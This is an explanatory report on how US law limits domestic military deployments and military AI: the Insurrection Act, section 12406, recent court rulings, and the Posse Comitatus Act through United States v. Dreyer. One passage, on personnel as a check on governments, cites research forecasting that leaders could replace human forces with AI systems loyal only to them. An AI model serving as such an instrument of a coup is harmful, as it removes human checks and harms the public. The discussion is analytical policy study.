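# Legal and institutional limits on military AI used inside a country's own borders

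## What is military AI at home, and why are soldiers kept out of policing?

Most democracies leave everyday law enforcement, such as patrols, searches and arrests, to the police. Soldiers prepare for war, and act against people in their own country only in emergencies or under special legal authority. Lawmakers wrote most of those rules with soldiers on the street in mind. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence (AI) software that can sift phone records, match faces or suggest where to send troops, often without anyone leaving a base. It is unsettled how far the old rules apply to such software. The question is most pressing during civil unrest, meaning protest, riot or other public disorder that falls short of armed conflict.

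The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Frequently asked questions*, defines military AI broadly as AI in any military system or operation, including weapons, decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. For domestic use, this definition needs narrowing, mainly by who operates the software, where, and on whom. The operator is the armed forces, another part of the defence ministry, or a contractor working for them. The software is used inside the country's own borders to watch, sort or help target civilians there.

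A city police department that runs face recognition therefore falls outside the definition, even if the army bought the same product. So do army programs that order spare parts or guide missiles at incoming aircraft. Foreign intelligence is harder to classify. A military analyst studying communications abroad may also collect those of people at home, and governments tend not to count that as domestic surveillance.

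### Three types of system

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about military AI rarely specify which system is meant, although a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. Three types matter here.

A decision support system is software that gathers data and offers an assessment, ranking or recommendation that a person then acts on. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide its possible jobs into describing a situation, forecasting what will happen and recommending what to do. One system may do only one of these. During a riot, for example, a system might rank ten neighbourhoods by the likelihood of violence and propose a number of soldiers for each, leaving the decision to the commander.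 Militaries have had similar tools since the 1970s, at first as decision trees that experts built by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and language models can write up the results as a briefing.

Surveillance analysis means using records about people to work out who they are, where they go and whom they associate with. Wood and colleagues class this kind of intelligence processing as decision support, which is technically correct, but it deserves its own name because it raises a separate legal question about whether the military may have the records at all. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Software that works out someone's daily routine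 from such data is doing surveillance analysis.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. No definition is universally accepted, as *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes, but the most cited one, from a US Department of Defense directive, is close to this. The Patriot air-defence missile system is an example when it is in "auto-fire" mode and engages the selected target by itself, whereas in manual mode a human operator makes that choice. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to show that whether a system decides or only advises can depend on its configuration and orders rather than on the machine. Autonomy also does not require AI, since air-defence systems generally run on simple rules, according to the ICRC.

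The international debate has focused mostly on autonomous weapons. At home, the other two types deserve more attention because a force can use them every day without firing at anyone. A decision support system that mistakes a bystander for a threat causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon would attack without that step. Human review offers less protection than it seems to, however, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

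### Soldiers, police and the bodies in between

DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, defines the armed forces in *The Armed Forces* (2015) by their primary purpose, national defence, and includes reserves as well as regular troops. Carrying guns does not make police part of the armed forces. According to DCAF's *Gendarmeries and Constabulary-Type Police* (2019), soldiers specialise in the appropriate use of maximal force and civilian police in minimal force. Soldiers are also subject to military discipline and military justice, while police officers usually have more individual discretion.

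Gendarmeries, such as France's Gendarmerie nationale and Italy's Carabinieri, are police forces with military characteristics. They may answer to a defence ministry, an interior ministry or both. No binding international norm requires police to be civilian. Lutterbeck notes in *The Paradox of Gendarmeries* that the role of these forces has grown since the 1990s, although Austria and Belgium dissolved theirs.

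The United States has the National Guard rather than a national gendarmerie. The Guard is a largely part-time force descended from the state militias. It normally answers to state governors, but the president can call it into federal service. Much of American law on domestic deployment depends on who commands the Guard at the time.

Intelligence agencies also make it hard to separate military from civilian use of AI. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, belongs to the Department of Defense (which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025), and a general or admiral normally leads it. The Central Intelligence Agency is civilian, but its paramilitary officers carry out raids and missile strikes, as the law professor Rosa Brooks describes in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025). Private contractors also guard bases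 and maintain weapons for the military. The ministry responsible for a system is therefore a better guide to whether its use is military than whether its operator wears a uniform, but this test still leaves out civilian agencies that run identical software.

### Why governments send troops anyway

Schnabel and Krupanski found in *Mapping Evolving Internal Roles of the Armed Forces* that many Western democracies were giving their armed forces a widening range of tasks at home. The usual ones are disaster relief, border support, guarding buildings and events, and helping to control unrest.

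Disaster relief is the least disputed use of soldiers at home. More than 50,000 National Guard members went to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and their work was essential to rescuing tens of thousands of people. Lawfare's *Deploying Soldiers on American Soil* describes a tracker of federal deployments since 2017 that includes unrest, border missions and the protection of federal property, but not hurricane or COVID-19 relief. Even relief work can start to resemble policing, however. During Katrina, the governor of Louisiana warned residents that the troops "know how to shoot and kill" after hearing confused reports of crime.

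The other tasks are more contested. Presidents of both parties have sent troops to the Mexican border, and *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement* (Angeloni and Tremitiere, 2026) calls the legal basis of some of those missions questionable. The general then in charge of the National Guard Bureau told lawmakers in 2024 that border duty gave the Guard "no military training value". Troops sent to guard buildings can easily end up blocking roads and then controlling crowds. In June 2025 the Trump administration sent 700 Marines and 4,000 federalized Guard troops to Los Angeles in connection with immigration raids, over the objections of state and city leaders. A federal judge later found that the troops had set up traffic blockades and controlled crowds in violation of the Posse Comitatus Act, the 1878 statute that bars using the federal military to execute the laws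 without express authority. Using troops to fight ordinary crime is even more disputed. That was the stated reason for sending more than 2,000 Guard troops into Washington, D.C., that August.

### The case for separation

The most practical objection to using soldiers as police is that they are trained for a different job. Police officers learn to calm confrontations and, if necessary, make arrests that will stand up in court, while soldiers learn to defeat an enemy. During the Los Angeles riots of 1992, Marines accompanying police on a domestic violence call misunderstood an officer's order and fired more than 200 rounds, though nobody died. In Detroit in 1967, Guard troops with little riot training arrived under orders to shoot looters, then came under federal command with orders to use minimum force. In the confusion, they killed at least eleven civilians. Giving soldiers more police training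 is not a simple fix. Charles Dunlap, an Air Force lawyer who later became a major general, argued in 1999 that turning soldiers into effective police erodes what makes them succeed in combat.

Anecdotes like these are easy to select, and Angeloni and Tremitiere write for Protect Democracy, which opposes such deployments. Their best statistical evidence comes from Mexico, where serious human rights complaints against federal forces were on average 150 to 218 percent higher in municipalities where the military took part in public safety operations than in those where it did not. Some of that gap may exist because governments send troops to the most violent places. But complaints did not rise comparably when troops did disaster relief, which suggests that the policing role itself matters. However, DCAF knows of no evidence that gendarmeries commit more abuses than civilian police, so abuses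 may result less from military status than from sending people to do police work without police training and supervision.

A second worry is loyalty to a single commander. American police answer to thousands of separate mayors, sheriffs and governors, so a president who wants them all to do something must persuade them. Federal troops all answer to the president. Brooks traces the American concern to the framers of the Constitution, who had lived under a British army that policed the colonies and regarded the military as the main potential threat to the new republic. They split authority over it between the president and Congress. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, points out that they did not ban soldiers from law enforcement outright; Congress added a partial ban only in 1878. Commanders can also disobey the president. When President Hoover ordered the Army to help clear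 protesting war veterans from Washington in 1932, General Douglas MacArthur went well beyond those orders, using tanks, bayonets and tear gas.

A government that can put soldiers among its opponents may also frighten them out of voting or protesting, even if no one fires a shot. DCAF observes that internal security missions have often served as a pretext for armed forces to interfere in politics, in the worst cases through coups. In 2020, several American states used National Guard members as poll workers, and many wore civilian clothes so that voters would not see uniforms at the polls. In April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declined to rule out sending troops to polling places for that November's elections.

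Brooks thinks this concern may be aimed at the wrong institution, because the military no longer has a near-monopoly on mass coercion. Her examples include the small team under Elon Musk that took control of federal payroll, personnel and data systems in early 2025. She has a point about where power now lies, though a large armed force under one command is no less dangerous because of it. Civilian agencies should be watched too, because rules that cover only soldiers will miss some of the same software when others use it.

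### When only troops will do

Police forces, however, are built for normal conditions. A flood, an armed uprising or several days of rioting can require more than a city or state can provide, and the army may be the only body with enough people, vehicles and supplies to respond. In those cases, refusing to use the army also harms people.

Sometimes local police are themselves the problem. In Detroit in 1943, amid mob violence and police brutality against Black residents, federal troops helped restore order, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, recommended that they stay until the unrest was over. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to block the integration of a Little Rock high school. President Eisenhower took control of the Guard from him and sent in the 101st Airborne Division to enforce the court rulings. Angeloni and Tremitiere accept both cases as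 legitimate. Few defenders of the separation between soldiers and police want an absolute ban. Most of the disagreement is over who judges that civilian means have failed, and on what evidence.

### Three kinds of limit

The rules that came out of this history restrict three different things.

Some limits restrict who may order a deployment. In the United States, a president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to take over a state's Guard or to send active-duty troops to enforce the law. In December 2025, the Supreme Court ruled against the administration in a dispute over the statute it had relied on to send Guard troops to Chicago.

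Other rules restrict what troops may do once they arrive. Troops can be lawfully deployed in a city and still have no power to search a house or arrest anyone.

The remaining rules restrict what data the military may collect, buy and keep about people at home. During the Vietnam War, a US Army program ran about 1,500 agents, infiltrated civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. It did this without occupying any streets, so limits on deployment and arrest cannot replace limits on data.

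All three have been helped by the fact that the work took a lot of people, though no statute mentions this. An order to deploy passes through officers and military lawyers who can question it. A cordon needs soldiers willing to stand in it. Compiling 100,000 files took those 1,500 agents, any of whom could have revealed the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, treats this as a general check on governments, which cannot antagonise their own security forces too far, and members of those forces can refuse orders.

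The check failed in 1942, when the Army carried out the mass detention of more than 100,000 Japanese Americans with the support of Congress and, later, the approval of the Supreme Court. Still, a government runs more risk when it needs thousands of people to cooperate than when it needs fifty. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders could one day replace human personnel entirely with AI systems loyal only to them, though this forecast concerns AI more broadly capable than humans. Less advanced AI can reduce the number of people needed for surveillance analysis. Older tools required analysts to sort material into categories before searching it, but language models can take in reports, transcripts and social media posts as they are and so, according to Just Security, process "more data with fewer people".

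## When can a US president send troops into American cities?

A president can send troops into an American city only if they are under federal command and the law allows their mission. Active-duty soldiers and Marines are already under federal command, so the president needs a legal basis only for their mission. National Guard members normally answer to their governor, so the president also needs a law that allows calling them up. Voss and Hickey, in *Tracking Domestic Deployments of the U.S. Military*, call the legal basis for the call-up a mobilization authority and the legal basis for the mission a mission authority. Several of the disputes since June 2025 have depended on whether one statute can supply both.

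Presidents can cite three main legal authorities for sending troops into American cities. Two are statutes, the Insurrection Act and section 12406 of Title 10 (the part of federal law on the armed forces). The third is a power to protect federal personnel and property, which presidents say comes directly from the Constitution.

### The Insurrection Act

Congress passed the first version of the Insurrection Act in 1792 and has amended it several times since. Once a president invokes it, federal troops may enforce the law against civilians, because the act is an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. The Brennan Center has counted only 30 crises in about 230 years in which presidents used the act, most recently the Los Angeles riots of 1992.

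Section 251 covers insurrection against a state's own government. The president can send troops under it only if the state legislature asks for help, or the governor if the legislature cannot meet. States have asked for troops during labour disputes, racial unrest and looting after disasters, according to the law professor Laura Dickinson's essay *How the Insurrection Act (Properly Understood) Limits Domestic Deployments of the U.S. Military* (2024).

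Section 252 lets the president send troops without a request from the state when the president "considers" that unlawful obstructions, assemblages or rebellion make it impracticable to enforce federal law there through ordinary court proceedings. The word "considers" leaves the judgement to the president, but it is hard to argue that ordinary proceedings are impracticable if courts are sitting and marshals can serve warrants.

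Section 253 also lets the president act without the state's consent, in two situations. The first is when violence or conspiracy deprives a group of people of their constitutional rights and the state cannot or will not protect them. Congress wrote this provision after the Civil War, when the Ku Klux Klan was attacking Black Americans across the South. The second is when violence or conspiracy "opposes or obstructs" the execution of federal law. Dickinson observes that, read literally, this could cover a small protest that gets in the way of federal officers, if two people had conspired to do it. The president can respond with the militia, the armed forces or "any other means", a phrase the act does not define.

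Under Section 254, a president who decides to use troops under the act must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse and go home within a limited time. The section sets no minimum time, but the requirement means nobody can invoke the act in secret. The act has few other procedural checks. *Trump Threatens to Invoke the Insurrection Act*, from Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, points out that the act sets no end date for a deployment and gives Congress no role. Other law still applies to the troops. Dickinson notes that the First and Fourth Amendments, on free speech and on searches, continue to protect civilians, and Lawfare points to statutes that shield elections from military interference.

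Government lawyers have usually read the act more narrowly than its words suggest. In 1964 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that a president could use section 253 without a state's request only if state authorities were involved in denying people their rights, or were so helpless that private violence amounted to the same thing. A smaller breakdown is enough where state officials are defying a federal court order, as at Little Rock in 1957. A 1975 Justice Department memo called the act a "last resort". On this reading, neither an ordinary protest nor a programme of deportations would qualify.

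This reading is vulnerable because a president can replace the lawyers who hold it. The 1964 argument also rests partly on the Fourteenth Amendment, which restrains states. That suits the trigger about constitutional rights better than the one about obstruction, since Congress doesn't need the Fourteenth Amendment to protect the enforcement of federal law. In *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, Braver and Desai (2026) argue instead that the drafting history places substantial limits on the president. No court has yet had to choose between these readings in a modern case.

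### Section 12406 and the protective power

Section 12406 lets the president call the National Guard into federal service when there is a foreign invasion or the danger of one, when there is a rebellion against the federal government or the danger of one, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce federal law. Until 2025, the executive branch in practice treated the section as authority only to put Guard members under federal command, and their mission needed some other legal basis. The second Trump administration has argued in court that the section can also authorize the mission.

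The protective power does not appear in any statute. Its defenders derive it from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, and say it allows troops to protect federal personnel, property and functions. Government lawyers add that protection is different from executing the laws, so the Posse Comitatus Act does not forbid it. That argument is plausible for soldiers guarding a courthouse, but much less so for soldiers accompanying immigration agents through a neighbourhood, because the federal function they are protecting there is law enforcement. Mirasola (2023), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, treats the use of inherent power for law enforcement as overreach that courts rarely, if ever, examine.

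### Who commands the National Guard

The same Guard member can serve in three legal statuses, and the limits change with the status.

| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | State law; the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply |
| Title 32 status | Governor | Federal government | State law and federal rules on the mission; the Posse Comitatus Act generally does not apply |
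| Federalized (Title 10) | President | Federal government | The Posse Comitatus Act applies, unless an exception such as the Insurrection Act does |

A governor must agree to a Title 32 deployment but cannot veto a Title 10 one. The president commands troops deployed under Title 10, but they normally face tighter limits on what they may do.

The District of Columbia is an exception. It has no governor, and the president is always commander-in-chief of its Guard. The mayor can object to a deployment but cannot block it. The Justice Department has long maintained that the Posse Comitatus Act does not cover the D.C. Guard unless the president formally federalizes it. On that view, the president can command the Guard in Washington under looser limits than those on federalized troops.

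In 2025 the administration extended this argument by claiming that section 502(f) of Title 32, under which Guard members can perform duty at the request of the president or the defence secretary, authorised both the call-up and the mission. Voss and Hickey call the argument novel. If it is right, section 502(f) places no limit on the mission except that one of those two officials must request it.

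Several governors sent Guard troops to Washington, D.C., in Title 32 status, which kept the troops nominally under their own governors' command. Doing the same in a state whose governor objected would be difficult, because a governor has no general authority to run military operations in another state. Federalizing the troops avoids this difficulty, since they then act for the national government. The administration federalized Texas troops before sending them to Illinois. Kwame Raoul, the Illinois attorney general, objected in a December 2025 statement that the framers had thought it impossible for a president to use one state's militia against another.

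### The deployments since June 2025

The first city was Los Angeles, where on 7 June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, President Trump used section 12406 to take control of part of California's National Guard without Governor Gavin Newsom's consent. *Court Upholds President's Control of California Guard*, from the National Guard Association of the United States, describes it as the first such deployment without a governor's permission since 1965. The Guard force shrank from 4,000 to about 300 over the summer, but the administration issued new orders in August and October to keep those troops under federal control, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025).

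On 11 August 2025, Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, and on that basis sent in more than 2,000 National Guard troops that month. A federal judge found the deployment unlawful in November, but an appeals court let the troops stay while it considered the case. In July 2026 the administration extended the mission by more than two years, to the end of Trump's term, according to ABC News (*National Guard deployment to DC will last through Trump's term*, 2026). The troops have become a familiar sight, but Reuters reviewed court documents and found that they play only a small role in law enforcement (Gunn, *National Guard troops have minimal impact on crime in DC, analysis finds*, 2026).

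The October 2025 deployment to Memphis differed because Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, agreed to it and kept command of the troops. Local officials who wanted to stop it therefore had to rely on Tennessee law. A state judge ruled in their favour that November, though the troops remained during the appeal.

In late September 2025, the administration federalized 200 members of the Oregon Guard for 60 days to protect an immigration building in Portland. A federal judge, Karin Immergut, blocked the order. The administration then sent some of the remaining Los Angeles troops to Oregon, and she blocked that too.

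The Chicago deployment began in early October with 300 members of the Illinois Guard. Texas troops brought the planned force to 500, according to the ACLU of Illinois (2025), a civil liberties group. On 9 October another federal judge, April Perry, barred the deployment. WTTW News' *Supreme Court Upholds Block of Trump's National Guard Deployment* reports that she had seen "no credible evidence" of a danger of rebellion in Illinois.

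The Supreme Court left Perry's order in place on 23 December 2025. On 31 December the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required the administration to return control of the remaining California troops to Newsom, according to SFist's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Trump Must Return Control of National Guard* (2025). The contested missions in all three cities then ended.

Deployments with a governor's support could continue. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Chicago over Trump in dispute over Guard* (2025) notes that the Chicago case concerned only troops sent over a governor's objection, and that Louisiana's Republican governor, Jeff Landry, was planning a Guard deployment. About 350 troops went to New Orleans at the end of that month.

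In January 2026, Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act over protests in Minneapolis against federal immigration operations. Hodge and Ghaith (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argue that using insurrection powers in those circumstances would be largely unprecedented and unlawful. Trump has made the threat repeatedly but had not carried it out by the beginning of December 2026. Tubman (2026), in *DHS memo shows Trump administration explored using National Guard in immigration enforcement*, reports that the administration also explored using Guard members as immigration officers, under a legal theory that no court has tested, in a Department of Homeland Security memo that came to light in September 2026.

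### What the courts decided about section 12406

The president initially prevailed in the first case, *Newsom v. Trump*. Charles Breyer, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled the Los Angeles call-up unlawful in June 2025, but a week later three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously put his order on hold. They rejected the administration's claim that courts could not review the president's decision. But they also held that being "unable" to execute the laws did not require total or near-total obstruction, according to the staff summary in the Ninth Circuit's *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025). The panel found that protesters' interference with federal officers was enough to meet the standard.

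Nobody in that first round paid much attention to the words "regular forces". The administration took them to mean civilian federal officers, such as immigration agents, which would have let the president call up the Guard whenever those officers could not cope. The Supreme Court rejected this reading by six votes to three in *Trump v. Illinois*.

The Court said "regular forces" likely means the regular US military, so the section requires that the president be unable to execute the laws *with the military*. The section probably applies only where soldiers could lawfully execute the laws, since it makes little sense to ask whether they are able to do something the law forbids them to try. Under the Posse Comitatus Act, they can do so only in exceptional situations. The government therefore had to identify a law that would allow soldiers to enforce the law in Illinois, and it had not. *Supreme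 Court Won't Let Trump Deploy National Guard in Illinois* (Richardson, 2025) quotes the order: "The President has not invoked a statute that provides an exception."

The administration's fallback argument relied on the protective power, but its own earlier position weakened that argument. If guarding federal buildings is not "executing the laws", the Posse Comitatus Act does not forbid it. But then being unable to guard buildings is not being unable to execute the laws either, so section 12406 does not apply. Reason (2025) quotes the Court as finding it "hard to see" a way around this. The order did not decide whether regular troops may use the protective power by themselves.

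Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result, but on the narrower ground that Trump had never made the required finding about the military. Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump's National Guard Occupation of Chicago* highlights his concern that the ruling could lead a president who cannot call up the Guard to send regular soldiers to protect federal property instead. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the majority had decided the case on an argument raised late, in an outside brief. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately.

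The order is important but provisional. It is a three-page, unsigned response to an emergency request, and it covers only what the statute "likely" means. Lower courts have still treated it as a serious obstacle. On 23 October 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit ruled against the president in the Los Angeles case and upheld an injunction. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, says that the ruling had little immediate effect because the troops had left months before, but values it for adopting a restrictive definition of "rebellion". The definition matters because rebellion is the condition a president would most naturally invoke now that the third condition is so hard to meet.

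None of these rulings interprets the Insurrection Act. Before the Supreme Court ruled, Executive Functions' *President Trump Holds the Legal Cards on the Use of the Military* argued that the dispute over section 12406 mattered little because the president had stronger powers available. In one respect, the Illinois order makes those powers more relevant. It identifies an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act as what the government's case lacked, and the Insurrection Act is the largest such exception.

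### How far courts defer to the president

Even strict conditions in a statute may do little to restrain a president who alone decides whether they are met. The starting point is *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, refused to report for duty in the War of 1812, and a court martial fined him. When officials seized his property to pay the fine, he sued, arguing in part that the call-up was invalid. Congress had allowed the president to call out the militia when invasion threatened, and Justice Joseph Story ruled against Mott, holding that the president's decision that such a threat existed was binding on everyone else. Story reasoned that an army could not work if each soldier judged for himself whether the emergency was real.

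Defenders of presidential power have since used the case to argue that courts must also accept the president's word. Lawfare disputes this, arguing that Story was dealing with a soldier's disobedience and did not need to decide whether courts could review deployments in general. The distinction is reasonable, although Story's language was broad. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), the Supreme Court declined to decide which of two rival governments in Rhode Island was lawful, which also favours the president's side.

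*Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) is more mixed. The governor of Texas had sent troops to enforce limits on oil production. The Supreme Court said that an executive facing disorder has a "range of honest judgment", but then examined the facts itself and ruled against the governor.

The Ninth Circuit combined these cases in June 2025. Under its test, the president's decision must reflect a "colorable" assessment of the facts and law, roughly meaning a plausible one, within that range of honest judgement. In October 2025 another panel applied the test to Portland and found the call-up of 200 Guard members likely lawful. Judge Ronald Gould, of the same court, complained that the rule gave the president "almost unfettered" power, as Law & Crime reported. In a December statement (2025), a Ninth Circuit judge urged the larger panel rehearing the Portland case to reconsider the standard.

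Presidents can still fail this test. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, gave Trump "great deference" and ruled against him anyway. In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit kept its deferential standard but found that the claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles did not meet it, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), a press release from Newsom's office, which won the case. Breyer had earlier found that the August and October 2025 extensions had no basis, because Los Angeles had long been calm and the local police could manage any protests. A president seems more likely to win under a deferential standard when he exaggerates real disorder than when he cites disorder that has ended.

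AI could affect the first kind of limit, the one on who may order a deployment, because the Ninth Circuit's test requires the president's assessment to be honest and plausible but not necessarily correct. If a decision support system forecast severe violence in a city and the president relied on that forecast, a judge applying the test might see little reason to ask how the software reached it, unless other evidence plainly contradicted it.

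In *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History* (2026), the law professor Joshua Braver agrees with the outcome in Los Angeles but argues that the courts misread the history of the deployment statutes, which he thinks counts against deference to the president. He would keep broad deference for only one of the Insurrection Act's four triggers, according to EconoTimes' *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026), which counts the two in section 253 separately. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In the Illinois case, it declined to say whether courts can review a president's findings under the third condition of section 12406 at all, according to a summary by Casemine, a legal research service.

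### Should Congress rewrite the law?

In *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, Mary McCord (2026), a former senior national security official at the Justice Department, calls the existing authorities outdated and open to abuse. She proposes replacing them with a single modern statute that includes limits courts can enforce and a right to judicial review. The events of 2025 particularly support having a single statute. When several legal routes exist, a president who loses on one can try another with different conditions, as Kavanaugh's warning about regular troops implies. Judicial review would also address the uncertainty left by *Martin v. Mott*, since Congress could tell courts how closely to examine the facts.

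A new statute might not fully control the protective power, because presidents say that this power comes from the Constitution. But the statute would still weaken their legal position. Courts still use a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, under which presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the expressed will of Congress.

Others would amend the existing laws. Dickinson describes proposals from lawyers across the political spectrum to define the triggers more tightly, remove references to private militias and require Congress to approve any deployment beyond a fixed period. Congress had enacted none of them when she wrote in 2024. In *Eliminating the Insurrection Act's Broadest Triggers and Deference* (2026), Braver says reform must be bolder. He would delete the obstruction trigger, end judicial deference and limit the protective power. A week earlier, he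 and Desai had argued for a narrow reading of the act's broadest trigger, but such a reading helps only if judges adopt it.

The case for wide presidential discretion starts with the act's history. *Don't Fear the Insurrection Act*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favours tighter immigration limits, points out that many opponents of a stronger act after the Civil War also opposed Reconstruction, the federal effort to protect the rights of freed slaves. Congress gave the president broad powers because state governments were failing, and sometimes unwilling, to protect their citizens. A law that required a governor's consent would have been useless at Little Rock. The group also quotes critics who call the act a "blank check", and treats their complaints as evidence that the president's discretion is that wide. This is a problem for reformers, who need to persuade Congress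 that the act is dangerously broad while persuading judges that it is not.

Another argument for deferring to the president is that courts act slowly. Riots can spread within hours, while the Los Angeles case took sixteen months to reach the ruling of October 2026. Judges also know less than the president about what is happening on the ground, and a mistaken injunction could cost lives.

These are good reasons to let a president act first, but weaker reasons to let troops stay without review, especially now that presidents have other forces to call on. Executive Functions notes that almost 137,000 federal officials had authority to carry firearms, make arrests or both in 2020, which the Congress of 1792 could not have imagined. A deadline for congressional approval would preserve most of the speed advantage, since the president could send troops at once and would need approval only to keep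 them there.

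## What does the Posse Comitatus Act forbid, and does it reach software?

The Posse Comitatus Act is the main limit on what troops may do once they have been lawfully sent into a city. The Act makes it a crime to "willfully" use any part of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws", unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorises it. Offenders face a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. A posse comitatus was the group of adults whom a sheriff could summon to help keep order. Before the Act passed in 1878, civilian officials commonly called on the Army for the same purpose.

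According to the Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*, Congress passed the act after white supremacists had returned to power in the South, to keep federal troops from interfering as southern states built the system of racial segregation known as Jim Crow. Some senators also accused the Army of controlling elections. People defend the act today because of a broader and older principle, that soldiers should not police civilians.

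The act does not cover the Coast Guard, which Congress gave its own police powers, and it covers National Guard members only while they are in federal service. Until a few years ago, the act named only the Army and the Air Force, and the Department of Defense applied similar limits to the Navy and Marines through its own rules.

Congress has also made many exceptions. The Brennan Center counts 26 statutes that let the military execute the law in certain circumstances. Besides the Insurrection Act, they include provisions on guano islands and federal timber in Florida. The Center argues that there are no constitutional exceptions, because nothing in the Constitution expressly lets the president use soldiers to enforce the law. The Department of Defense disagrees, claiming that commanders may act on their own in a sudden, large disturbance if they cannot get the president's approval in time.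 No court has tested that claim. Courts do accept an unwritten exception for military purposes, which lets military investigators pursue crimes committed by service members or on bases.

### Three tests from Wounded Knee

The act does not define what it means to execute the laws. Courts had to work this out after protesters occupied Wounded Knee, South Dakota, in 1973 and the military became involved in the government's response. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Military Support for Customs and Border Protection Along the Southern Border* (2021) sets out the three tests that came from those cases.

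One test is whether troops took a direct, active part in law enforcement. In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), a federal judge classed arrests, searches, interviewing witnesses and investigating crime as active. He classed advising police on tactics, delivering equipment and taking aerial photographs as passive and therefore lawful.

Courts have also asked whether military involvement "pervaded" the work of civilian officials. This test can apply to soldiers who never meet a civilian but in effect run the investigation.

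The last test is whether the military subjected citizens to regulatory, proscriptive or compulsory power, meaning that it directed them, prohibited them from doing something or coerced them. In *Bissonette v. Haig* (1985), the plaintiffs complained that soldiers at Wounded Knee had confined them with armed roadblocks and watched them from the air. A federal appeals court held that the roadblocks, if proved, would violate the act because they restrained people's movement, but that the aerial surveillance would not.

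The same conduct can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the Ninth Circuit, military help is unlawful if it fails any one of them. The Office of Legal Counsel has often applied all three without deciding which is right.

### What the military may do for the police

In 1981 Congress tried to clarify the law with provisions now codified at 10 U.S.C. 271–275. The military may give police any relevant information collected in the normal course of training or operations, lend them equipment and facilities, and train and advise them. Military personnel may also maintain equipment and, if the head of a federal law enforcement agency asks, operate it. But section 275 requires the defence secretary to issue rules against their direct participation in "a search, seizure, arrest, or other similar activity".

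The department's rules are more detailed than the statute. They prohibit its soldiers and civilian employees from collecting evidence for civilian police, acting as investigators or surveilling individuals.

Government lawyers have already applied these provisions to automated analysis. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security asked for troops to watch screens at border crossings and checkpoints. A customs system would collect data such as licence plates and display an alert if it found a concern. The troops would pass on the alert, and a civilian officer would decide what to do. The Office of Legal Counsel approved the request on the grounds that the troops would be operating equipment. It read the ban on surveillance as covering only activities such as "the targeting and tracking of specific individuals".

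The office has also taken a narrow view of searches. In a 1991 opinion on infrared cameras, it concluded that a search counts as direct participation in law enforcement "at most" when soldiers have physical contact with civilians or their property. If that is correct, almost nothing a soldier does with software alone could count as such a search. The Brennan Center complains that the distinction between participating in law enforcement and supporting it has made military involvement at the Mexican border routine.

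### United States v. Dreyer

A case about a computer search suggests the opposite. In 2010 Steve Logan, a civilian agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service in Georgia, began looking for people who shared child sexual abuse images online. He used a program called RoundUp, which searched a public file-sharing network for the digital fingerprints of known files. It could search by area but could not pick out members of the military. When colleagues in Washington State asked for help in 2011, he searched the entire state.

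RoundUp found a computer that was sharing several of the files, and Logan downloaded two images and a video from it. To learn who owned the computer, he requested a subpoena, writing that the area had a large military presence. The internet provider identified the owner as Michael Dreyer, a civilian who had once served in the Air Force. Logan sent his report to Navy colleagues in Washington, who gave it to the local police. The police obtained a warrant, searched Dreyer's home and arrested him. A federal jury convicted him, and he received an 18-year sentence.

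Dreyer argued that the courts should exclude the evidence from his trial because the military should not have investigated him. In 2014 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed (Justia, *United States v. Dreyer*, 2014). All three judges found that Logan had broken the rules against direct participation. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that if the Navy could search a whole state in case some users were sailors, its agents could also stop suspected drunk drivers in downtown Seattle in case one was in the military. Two of the three judges voted to exclude the evidence because the searches were routine and the government still insisted they were lawful.

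A larger, eleven-judge panel reheard the case, *United States v. Michael Dreyer*, in 2015. Judge Christen (2015) wrote for eight of the judges that Logan had clearly broken the rules. He had started and led the investigation, and his report was the basis for the police warrant. His search also had no genuine military purpose, since he knew it would cover countless civilian computers.

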